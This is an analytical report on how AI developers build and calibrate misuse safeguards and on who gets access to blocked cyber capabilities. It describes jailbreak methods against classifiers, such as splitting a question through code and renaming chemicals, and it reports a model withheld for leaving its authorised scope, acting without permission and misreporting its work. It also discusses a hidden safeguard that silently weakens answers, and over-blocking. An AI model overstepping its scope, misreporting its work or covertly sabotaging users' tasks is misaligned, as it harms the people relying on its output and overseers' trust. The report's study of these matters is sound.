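Developers can also make attacks on their safeguards more expensive. Anthropic charges for some requests even when it blocks them before the model has written anything, according to its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The charges are meant to disrupt coordinated attacks, and they apply only in categories where Anthropic's false positive rates are lowest, such as biology. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it also began keeping all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread across many requests.

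A complicated project such as making a weapon usually requires correct answers to many questions, so developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work for a whole class of harmful requests. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, the Anthropic researchers Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a hypothetical project of 50 steps to illustrate how incomplete answers reduce the chance of finishing. They assumed that a user of an unprotected model would succeed at each step 95% of the time. For a protected model, they assumed that an attacker would get a full answer 60% of the time and half the detail otherwise, and that half the detail would lead to success in 50% of cases. The chance of success at each step is then 77%, and the chance of finishing all 50 falls from about 8% to about two in a million.

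Sharma and colleagues offer this only as an illustration. They treat the steps as independent and acknowledge that a real novice could often recover from a mistake by asking again.

### From a written list to a working classifier

People have to define harmful and benign requests before a classifier can tell them apart. Sharma and colleagues begin with a "constitution", a written list of what the classifier should block and what it should allow. Their list for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up production, but allows explanations of household chemicals, common medicines and high-school chemistry.

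Sharma and colleagues then turn the list into thousands of training examples. They ask a language model without safety training to write requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. They translate and paraphrase these examples, and wrap some in known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognise the same request in different forms. They also add benign material from contractors. Finally, they train the classifier, itself a language model, to predict whether each example should be allowed or blocked.

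The list of allowed content is as important as the list of forbidden content. When Sharma and colleagues left out training examples based on the allowed list, the classifier's ability to stop jailbreaks fell by more than 40%. Part of the reason is that they held false positives to a fixed limit. A classifier that cannot recognise innocent chemistry reaches that limit by blocking innocent questions, and the developer then has to loosen the threshold.

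The list also has to mark which harmful requests the classifier should leave for other safeguards to stop. The chemical-weapons classifier learns to ignore requests to forge an identity card or hack a hospital, because they have nothing to do with chemical weapons.

Sharma and colleagues set the blocking thresholds by capping false positives and choosing the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those caps, without estimating L. The classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false positive rate on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. This approach is practical because a company can measure its false positives but not the harm of a catastrophe. But a cap still implies a value for L. If a company stops tightening its thresholds when catching one more harmful request would mean blocking 100,000 more benign ones, it is acting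 as if L were about 100,000 times B, even if no one has discussed that figure.

### What the first version achieved

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it, about 183 of whom actively took part. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for finding one jailbreak that would extract detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. None got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

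But the prototype was far too strict for ordinary use. It would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

The researchers then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. They expanded the list of allowed content, adjusted the thresholds and used a smaller model as the classifier. This version raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests, the protected model blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts, while the same model without classifiers blocked 14%.

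The best numbers from the two versions should not be combined. The 3,000 hours of human attacks tested the prototype, which refused 44% of traffic, while the later system with the low refusal rate was tested only with automated attacks. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's wider range of weapons, the resulting system refused about 1.74% of traffic.

An average over all traffic also hides who gets blocked. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from a general knowledge test, but 26% of those from a much harder test written for specialists. Most people never ask about chemistry and would hardly notice the safeguards, while a research chemist might lose a quarter of the answers. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes while stopping the same share of attacks, which suggests that the mistakes came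 partly from the classifier's limited grasp of chemistry.

### A cheaper second version

Attackers later found weaknesses in this design. Some scattered a harmful question through a long piece of code and asked the model to reassemble the question. Others had the model replace the names of chemicals with harmless words, so that a classifier that checked only the answer would not flag it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes both attacks and a new system built to resist them.

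The main change is that one classifier now reads the answer together with the request. A strange answer about food flavourings looks more suspicious next to a request that explains the code. This classifier needs more compute, so Cunningham and colleagues put a probe in front of it. The probe is a simple formula that uses numbers the main model has already computed while writing its answer. It scores all traffic with almost no extra compute and sends about 5.5% to the full classifier. The system then combines the two scores for those exchanges into a final score.

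An alarm at the first stage only triggers a closer look, so this stage can raise many false alarms without annoying anyone. Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs.

| Design | Computing cost of the safeguard (earlier design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, separate checks on request and answer | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
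| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The final design uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single classifier that reads both request and answer. Its gain in accuracy is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025, but their own version of the earlier design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the apparent improvement comes from something other than the new architecture.

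The evidence on robustness is also limited, because serious weaknesses are rare. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final design and found one serious weakness, an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the usual detail. If they had found weaknesses at the same rate as in the earlier design, they would have expected about 3.7 in the same number of attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final design, but experts outside the bounty programme found some for the third design in the table, using automated tools and considerable effort.

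A better classifier can reduce both false positives and false negatives, which moving the threshold cannot do. Developers have adopted two-stage checks. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that in Claude Opus 5, a probe checks every request and passes anything suspicious to a second model. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI also uses a first stage that takes little compute, though it looks for sensitive topics, while their own first stage looks for jailbreaks.

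### Answering part of the question

A classifier either blocks an answer or lets it through, but many dual-use questions have a part that is safe to answer. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to look for that part. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and what was wrong with the older one.

OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave a full answer to a technical question about igniting a material used in fireworks when the question read like an engineering problem, but refused when asked for the same information more bluntly. It had been trained to judge what the user seemed to intend. An attacker could get around that by changing the tone, even though the answer would be just as useful for making a bomb.

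With safe completion, OpenAI trains the model to judge its own answer. The model can answer fully, give general information without operational detail, or refuse and suggest a safer alternative. OpenAI's policy now depends on whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to causing harm, which it calls "meaningful facilitation". The model answers a question about how thieves steal cars with a broad overview of well-known methods. If a user states an intention to hurt someone, the model should refuse to give even general information.

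During training, one automated grader scores each answer for safety and another scores it for helpfulness, both from 0 to 1. The model's reward is the product of the two scores. A complete set of dangerous instructions might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. A safe overview that scores 1 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness earns 0.6, so the model learns to prefer it over the other two.

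Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT traffic. The fairest comparison is between two versions of one model that differed only in safety training. On dual-use prompts, the version trained with safe completions gave fewer unsafe answers and was slightly more helpful. On clearly malicious prompts, it was about as safe overall and much more helpful, mainly because it offered warnings and alternatives where the other version refused. It gave unsafe answers slightly more often on malicious prompts about illicit activity, although its unsafe answers tended to be less harmful.

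On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the two versions were equally safe, and the new training raised helpfulness by about half a point on a four-point scale. On the same prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But GPT-5 was newer and more capable in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence of the training method's effect.

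Human reviewers who did not see OpenAI's policy reached similar conclusions. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% of the old version's. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of cases and the old version more helpful in 30%.

Safe completion makes caution less of a burden for students and curious readers, who may need only the overview. It helps professionals less, because they often need the operational detail it withholds. It also does little to stop an attacker who asks for harmless-looking pieces and assembles them later.

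The reward also does not reflect the scale of a catastrophe. The worst possible answer earns zero, the same as any other clear violation, even though it might do a million times more harm than a refusal. Safe completion is an alternative to simple refusal in training, but a developer worried about catastrophes still needs classifiers and monitoring around the model.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method for steering a model's refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives without changing which requests it refuses.

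### Where Anthropic drew the line for Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which the company considered too dangerous for general release and gave only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Almost all the difference in risk between the two therefore depended on the safeguards.

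Anthropic set up classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. The fallback offers protection only if the weaker model cannot do the dangerous task.

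Anthropic says it also made what it calls the safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. This margin is the band of probably benign requests that the company blocks on purpose to miss fewer harmful ones. In terms of the decision rule, it lowered the blocking threshold because it thought L was very large. The margin also protects against mistakes in the classifier's scores. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the boundary reaches requests that are probably harmless, and an attacker has to get much further to reach the dangerous ones.

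Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company launched Fable 5 "with almost all biology queries blocked". Its earlier classifiers had covered only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic said it no longer trusted that approach because well-resourced attackers might seek help with risky research that looked legitimate, and because models had become much better at real scientific tasks. In one test, its strongest models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. The viruses in the test are useful for delivering gene therapies, but Anthropic worried that the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

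Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the day after the launch, a journalist asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the system passed the question to the weaker Opus 4.8. The same question soon got a normal answer, it says. This excessive caution probably did the user almost no harm, since Opus 4.8 can explain protein well. False positives do more harm when the question is difficult and only the stronger model could answer it, such as a chemist's question about a new drug. A harmful user would also gain the most from answers to such questions, so both B and L are high.

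Some blocks would have puzzled users even more. According to the help page, the classifiers check everything the model reads, so a file or search result can trigger a fallback even if the user's own message is harmless.

Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05% refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured, because a session can contain many requests and Fable 5's classifiers covered far more subjects than weapons. Like the earlier averages, it also doesn't show how unevenly fallbacks were spread across users, since a biologist might see one in almost every session and a novelist might never see one.

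In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert found the visible biology and cybersecurity filters frustrating and apparently quite sensitive, but accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use them. He objected much more strongly to a separate safeguard that would have weakened some answers without notifying the user.

Anthropic chose broad classifiers mainly for speed. Blocking too much biology let it release Fable 5 to programmers, writers and analysts immediately, whereas waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release for everyone by weeks or months. This is a good argument against waiting, because a delay would have left biologists with only the older models anyway and kept Fable 5 from everyone else.

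The argument depends on the safeguards working. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours attacking the cybersecurity classifiers before release and found no universal jailbreak. However, Anthropic disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Delaying the release would have avoided that risk until the model came out.

Anthropic could in principle have blocked questions about virology and toxicology and allowed questions about nutrition, so speed alone also doesn't show that it had to block almost all of biology. But separating these topics reliably required a more detailed list of benign uses and a classifier trained on it, which Anthropic did not finish until August.

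## Who gets access to capabilities that are blocked for the general public?

A defender and an attacker can both ask a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code", the example in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Even a precise classifier can't tell identical requests apart, but a developer that knows something about the senders may be able to. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues more generally that risk depends on the user and how much the company knows about them, as well as on the model.

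### How vetting changes the decision

Vetting changes the probability of harm that a developer compares with its blocking threshold. The numbers below are invented.

Suppose 1,000 people ask for a working attack on a known software flaw, and one of them plans to use it on somebody else's system. Each request then has a 0.1% chance of being harmful. If the loss from answering a harmful request is 10,000 times the loss from blocking a benign one, the developer should block any request with more than about a 0.01% chance of being harmful, which includes all 1,000 of these.

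Suppose all 1,000 people apply for access, and the vetting process approves 80% of honest applicants and 2% of attackers. About 799 honest people get in, and an average of 0.02 attackers. The chance that an approved user is an attacker is now about 1 in 40,000, or 0.0025%, which is low enough for the developer to answer.

The same vetting isn't good enough if L is a million times B. The threshold is then 0.0001%, and an approved user is still 25 times too risky. The developer would need a process that approves honest applicants about 1,000 times as often as attackers, rather than 40 times. This is a good reason to have several tiers of access and to require more proof for more dangerous work.

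Vetting also gives the developer more reason to suspect people without approval. In the example, about 200 honest people and 0.98 attackers remain in this group, so the chance that any given one of them is an attacker rises from 0.1% to about 0.5%. A developer that applied the rule mechanically would treat these people more strictly than before the programme existed, although their behaviour has not changed.

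### What vetting cannot show

An identity check confirms who applied for access, but it can't show how that person will use the answers or whether someone else will be using the account next month.

Stolen accounts could easily be a bigger problem than attackers who pass the vetting. If a company approved 40,000 people at the rate in the example, about one of them would be an attacker. If thieves took over one account in 1,000, they would have 40. Stricter screening would prevent almost none of those thefts, which is why the companies also require approved users to secure their logins.

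Insiders are harder to stop because their credentials can be genuine. A penetration tester, whom companies hire to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, could still attack a former employer. A background check might find a past conviction, but it wouldn't reveal what the person intends to do. The developer also can't easily tell whether the system a user wants to attack belongs to a client. Anthropic asks professional attack teams to confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and OpenAI requires legal attestations. The risk to their careers gives professionals a reason to answer truthfully, but it doesn't deter someone using a stolen identity.

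The companies therefore keep monitoring people after approving them, which usually requires keeping records of what they ask. Monitoring limits the damage from a bad approval, but it may detect misuse only after the model has answered.

### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with identity checks for individuals and an invite-only programme for research teams that needed more permissive models. Approved users still had to follow OpenAI's usage policies, and the company said it would continue to prevent data theft, malware creation and unauthorised testing.

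In April, OpenAI announced that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Members of new, higher tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work. This model could also analyse compiled software without the source code, which helps people who study malware. OpenAI warned that it might not offer the model with zero data retention, an arrangement under which it doesn't store customers' requests. Government agencies went through the same vetting as commercial customers, according to a source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026).

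OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) demonstrates the tiers with two requests. The first was for a working attack on a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards declined and offered safer help, such as a tool for finding vulnerable versions. With Trusted Access, the same model wrote the attack and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on. The second request was to run the attack against a live website. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declined, while GPT-5.5-Cyber built the tool and tested it successfully on a local copy of the vulnerable service. OpenAI thus put the boundary between these last two tiers roughly where a user goes from demonstrating a flaw to attacking a running system.

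In August, OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue removes the system-level checks around general-purpose models for tasks such as finding flaws, analysing malware and responding to incidents. Red gives access to models trained for cybersecurity, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the models completed advanced requests, such as getting around a login or combining several flaws into one attack:

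| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference on this test because GPT-5.6 Sol's own training still led it to refuse. OpenAI overcame these refusals by training a separate model. The test consists of the kind of work OpenAI reserves for Red, so it doesn't show how much Blue helps with ordinary defence.

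By mid-November, Blue users got fewer refusals from two newer models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but needed Red to get fewer refusals from Astra. OpenAI had also added another level of approval within Red for GPT-6 Cyber, which it claims outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company offered the model first to a limited number of Red customers. OpenAI requires these organisations to connect from approved internet addresses.

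Individuals who apply for OpenAI's Daybreak need a paid plan and must turn on Advanced Account Security, which replaces ordinary logins with stronger ones. They must also register a physical security key (a passkey saved on a phone doesn't count) and then pass an identity check. Anyone who later turns off Advanced Account Security can lose access and has to verify again, with no guarantee of getting back in. OpenAI rejects applicants under 18 and doesn't offer Daybreak in every region.

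### Anthropic's programmes

Anthropic began with a much smaller group. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026), access to its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find weaknesses in their own systems. For other security professionals, Anthropic had a Cyber Verification Program with a single level of access, which in July covered only its Opus and Sonnet models.

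On 6 October, Anthropic combined the two schemes and introduced three tiers. The table shows the rules as of early December, from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work unlocked | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Authorised penetration testing, development of attack code and tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers |
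| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Security controls | Multi-factor login; access keys replaced at least every seven days | Also phishing-resistant login, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks | Also single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |
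| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though high demand has caused delays | None |

Individuals must have a government photo ID ready and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work and accept the programme's terms. After approval, a company's administrator usually has to assign access to particular staff.

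Red Team Access also requires evidence of past work. A testing firm can show a recent public credit for discovering a flaw, or an industry accreditation. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent client reference or redacted piece of work. This evidence is more useful than an ID alone because faking a record of legitimate testing is much harder than borrowing someone's passport, but some competent people don't have it.

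Anthropic and the US government together review every applicant for Specialized Access. The government's involvement may reveal risks that the company couldn't find by itself, but a foreign bank or electricity company must then pass a review that involves another country's government.

Anthropic requires data retention in all three tiers, except for organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models. For a security company, this can mean letting Anthropic store details of flaws that the company's clients have not fixed. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud systems they control.

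By default, approved organisations can use the models only for their own security. A firm needs separate approval to use them for clients, and Anthropic does not yet approve products that let customers write their own prompts. If it did, people it had never vetted could get the same capabilities through an approved firm.

No tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a service until it stops working) or physical damage. Approval for cybersecurity doesn't loosen the biology safeguards, and Anthropic has a separate Life Sciences Verification Program for biology. The separation makes sense because a record of finding software flaws doesn't show whether someone needs help with a biological virus. Vetting in biology also has to be stricter if a successful biological attack could do more damage than a cyberattack.

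### One model at three levels of access

Anthropic tested how much its tiers changed what Claude Opus 5.5 would do. It used CyScenarioBench, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out cyber operations with several stages. The model had five attempts at each of ten challenges. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* gives the results:

| Access | Trials blocked | Trials completed |
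|---|---|---|
| No special access | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50, at some point | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

Under Red Team Access, the safeguards blocked none of this work, so the 16 failures presumably reflect the limits of the model's ability. Defense Access kept most of the restrictions by design, because Anthropic reserves penetration testing and attack development for the higher tier.

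Only four attempts succeeded under Defense Access, but an attacker could try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, an attacker with a stolen Defense account would have a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The attempts probably aren't independent, because all four successes could have come from the same easy challenge. Anthropic might also notice the blocked attempts and close the account. But the safeguards blocked the other 46 attempts at unspecified points, and a model could give an attacker useful help before it is stopped.

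The test can't show whether Anthropic approves the right people, because nobody in it applied for access. Anthropic could check this by asking testers to apply with false identities and counting how many were approved, and by asking known security researchers to apply and counting how many were rejected. The test also doesn't measure how often Defense Access still interrupts legitimate defensive work, which Anthropic acknowledges can happen in every tier.

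### Keeping a model from the public

A developer can also limit a capability to a small group. This is the strictest setting. It protects the public even if the classifiers would have failed, but people outside the group can't use the capability at all.

When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to a handpicked group in April, it was the first AI company to take this approach with a new model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic said defenders needed time to repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Glasswing partners used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems between April and July. Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software between April and October. More than 33,000 of the flaws were critical or high in severity. The head start protects people only to the extent that the flaws are then repaired, and these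 figures don't show how many were.

Outsiders can sometimes reach a model even when its developer withholds it from the public. *Openai daybreak security ai* reports that at least a few unauthorised parties gained access to Mythos despite the restrictions. Each additional partner increases this risk because it has employees, accounts and computers that an intruder could target.

Anthropic had at first reserved Mythos Preview for selected companies. Six months later, by October, it had made a newer model, Mythos 5.1, available in all three tiers of its verification programme. An independent researcher with a paid plan and Defense Access could use it, though with more safeguards than a Red Team customer.

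OpenAI released Astra, its first model rated Critical for cybersecurity, in stages. In September it gave the model to a limited group of organisations in its Daybreak programme and planned to offer it to paying ChatGPT customers within days. It kept the most powerful cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). This would let ordinary customers use Astra for writing or programming while OpenAI restricted the cyber work that worried it most.

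OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed in September. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Vetting users can't solve this problem, because even when an honest user gives the model a permitted task, it may attack a system the user never mentioned. OpenAI later tried to reduce this risk in GPT-6 Cyber, partly by training it in a simulation of the July break-in at Hugging Face.

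### Researchers without an organisation

Anthropic bars individuals from Red Team Access, however experienced they are. Many of the required controls, such as background checks and company devices, depend on the user having an employer. Bug bounty hunters, who earn money by reporting flaws, can get Defense Access to analyse and confirm a flaw, but developing attack code requires Red Team Access. Yet they may need a working attack to persuade a company that the flaw is serious.

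Excluding individuals is easier to defend if Anthropic can't verify them as reliably as firms. But a year-old company with two certified testers can qualify, while a researcher with ten years of published discoveries can't. Anthropic could admit individuals with strong records and monitor them more strictly. In August, OpenAI announced that it was opening both Blue and Red to approved individuals, so at least one developer thought it could manage the risk.

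Location can matter as much as experience. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, Alenezi asked for help after about ten failed attempts to verify an ID card and passport for OpenAI's programme. According to the thread, Saudi Arabia is on OpenAI's list of supported countries. OpenAI says only that it can't approve accounts in some regions under its current verification and eligibility requirements. A developer may have legal reasons for such limits, or be unable to check some countries' documents. But defenders in those places must still protect their systems from attackers who can use other tools.

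### Losing access without an explanation

In August 2026, several users complained on OpenAI's forum that they had suddenly lost access to Daybreak Blue. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one user describes losing access without warning after more than a month. By this account, OpenAI's support staff confirmed a technical issue and told the user to apply again. The second check found the user ineligible, and support said it could not change that result or restore the earlier one. Another user reported that support would not explain why the account's status had changed.

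OpenAI apologised. It said it had corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts, and called this "our error". The statement does not make clear whether OpenAI had removed people it meant to keep or had originally approved people who did not qualify. OpenAI invited affected users to reapply but did not promise to restore their access.

The forum posts are users' own accounts, and outsiders can't tell whether those users should have qualified. But the dispute shows a weakness in how OpenAI applied its principles. In April, the company had promised "clear, objective criteria" and said it wanted to avoid deciding arbitrarily who gets access. An automated check may apply the same rule to everyone, but the rule isn't clear to people who can't find out why they failed.

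OpenAI has a good reason to keep some checks secret, since attackers could use a detailed explanation to prepare a better application. It could still let a human reviewer reconsider a decision without revealing the checks to the applicant. The argument for such a review is especially strong when the company's error has interrupted someone's work. But OpenAI's support staff can't override a verification decision. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, but reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

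### The advantage of large companies

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that selective access gives AI companies power over competition in the security industry. A security firm with a better model may find flaws faster than an equally skilled rival that is still waiting for approval. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, company researcher Fouad Matin said that no one should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

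The early participants were nevertheless mostly large companies. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names 17 organisations that had signed up. Eight were banks or investment companies, and most of the others were technology or security firms. There is a reasonable case for starting with them, because a large bank or security vendor protects many customers and is easy for a developer to verify. But a small hospital may have nobody on duty when an attack begins, and would gain more from an AI system that could do part of the work.

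OpenAI's main support for smaller teams was $10 million in credits for using its models. The first credits went to four specialist security companies. Recipients still need approval to use the more permissive models. Anthropic lets smaller security firms, open-source maintainers and individual researchers apply for Defense Access, and it expects many companies doing defensive work to qualify. However, existing Glasswing members move into Specialized Access without new approval for the models they already use, so the companies Anthropic chose in April keep their advantage.

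Outsiders could judge how much of an advantage large organisations have in getting access if developers published how many large and small organisations apply, how many they approve and how long each group waits. It would also help to know how often developers later ban approved accounts in each group, because a low approval rate for small organisations would be easier to justify if they misused access more often.

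In late October, OpenAI told members that it would use data from Daybreak Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had chosen not to share it. Some users objected that OpenAI might train models on their work and then compete with their businesses. Matin told Johnson that users could still opt out of model training, and that OpenAI would use the data only to prevent abuse. That answers their objection if OpenAI keeps abuse prevention separate from model training, but users can't directly check whether it does.

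## How do companies document these choices?

Security teams that use Daybreak mostly have to trust OpenAI's account of how it handles their data. Outsiders also have to trust developers about most safeguard decisions, because they can check only what companies publish, which leaves out the full test results, the classifier settings and the reasoning behind the decisions.

Someone who wanted to check a decision, such as Anthropic's choice to block almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5, would need to know:

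- what level of danger the company had decided in advance to act on
- what evidence it had, and how uncertain that evidence was
- who disagreed, inside or outside the company, and why
- which alternatives it rejected, such as delaying the release
- what finding would make it change the decision

Readers can use the threshold and the evidence to check whether the company followed its own rule, and the other items help them judge whether the result was sensible. That is harder to judge when a company publishes only the argument that prevailed, because almost any decision can look inevitable without the arguments against it.

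### Frameworks and their revisions

Companies record thresholds in a framework before they have a model to apply them to. The wording has to be precise enough for readers to notice if the company ignores a threshold. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, defines weapons uplift relative to a world without generative AI, so readers at least know which comparison to ask for.

According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, staff prepare one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, and the Safety Advisory Group uses both to judge the remaining risk. Under the framework, OpenAI's leadership decides on the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions.

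Those two reports would contain much of what a reader needs. OpenAI promised to publish its "Preparedness findings with each frontier model release", which The Decoder understood to mean the reports themselves, but the published findings could contain much less. A reader might learn that the group considered the safeguards sufficient without learning whether any member disagreed or whether the leadership had ever overruled the group.

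According to The Decoder, OpenAI may adjust its framework's requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, as long as overall risk does not rise. To check such a decision, a reader would need OpenAI's estimates of overall risk before and after the adjustment.

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The company said the document, most of which dates from 2023, no longer fits the systems it is building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It also said the changes to its safety practices were part of a wider tightening and not solely a response to the Hugging Face breach (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*).

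OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version of its framework by early December. In the meantime, it rated Astra Critical and released it using thresholds from the old version, which it had already called outdated. Outsiders can't easily tell which parts of the old framework the company still follows.

Anthropic makes revisions easier to follow by keeping a public log of its policy versions, half of them with the changes marked. On 26 May 2026, it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new wording is narrower, because it covers only models that could substitute for scarce human expertise and leaves out other ways a model might help.

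Anthropic's other documents suggest why the change mattered. In February, Anthropic judged in its *Risk Report* (2026), a periodic assessment of all its models, that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet "provide uplift to already well-resourced actors" making novel weapons. In June, two weeks after the revision, Anthropic wrote in a system card that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the threshold.

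The new threshold may well be better, since almost any capable model gives a skilled team some help. But a reader who saw only the June judgement would not know the threshold had just changed. Anthropic could have made the decision much easier to check by publishing its judgement of Mythos 5 under both the old and new wording.

### System cards

A system card is usually the best place to find evidence about a model's abilities. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex gave enough detail about one cybersecurity test for readers to work out that the model had solved about one more challenge than its predecessor, and to judge how much that result should count.

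The card usually comes out with the model, so critics can't object until the company has decided. It also gives little information about safeguards that protect many models. Anthropic says its own cards cover "some dimensions of risk", mainly capabilities.

A company that holds a model back may not publish a card for it. OpenAI publishes its findings with each frontier release, but it never released GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained that decision in a Wall Street Journal interview, which thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes at length. She said the model was worse than its predecessor at telling users honestly what it had done, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Readers therefore know OpenAI's reasons, but they would also need the evaluation scores to judge how close the decision was.

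### The safeguard that users could not see

In the system card for Fable 5, Anthropic disclosed that the model would weaken its help with building frontier AI models and would not tell the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect 0.03% of traffic. Fable 5's other safeguards were visible to users.

Anthropic defended the secrecy by arguing that hidden measures can be narrower. People who see a block notice know they have reached the boundary and can rephrase the request until the notice disappears. A developer that expects this probing needs a wide safety margin, which catches more harmless requests. If users get no signal, the developer can keep the boundary close to the requests that worry it.

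AI researchers objected that the safeguard could corrupt their results without their noticing. Suppose a researcher asks Fable 5 to write code for two training methods, then compares the methods. If the system weakens the code for one without telling her, the other will look better. She might abandon a good idea or publish a false result, whereas a visible refusal would have delayed her by an afternoon.

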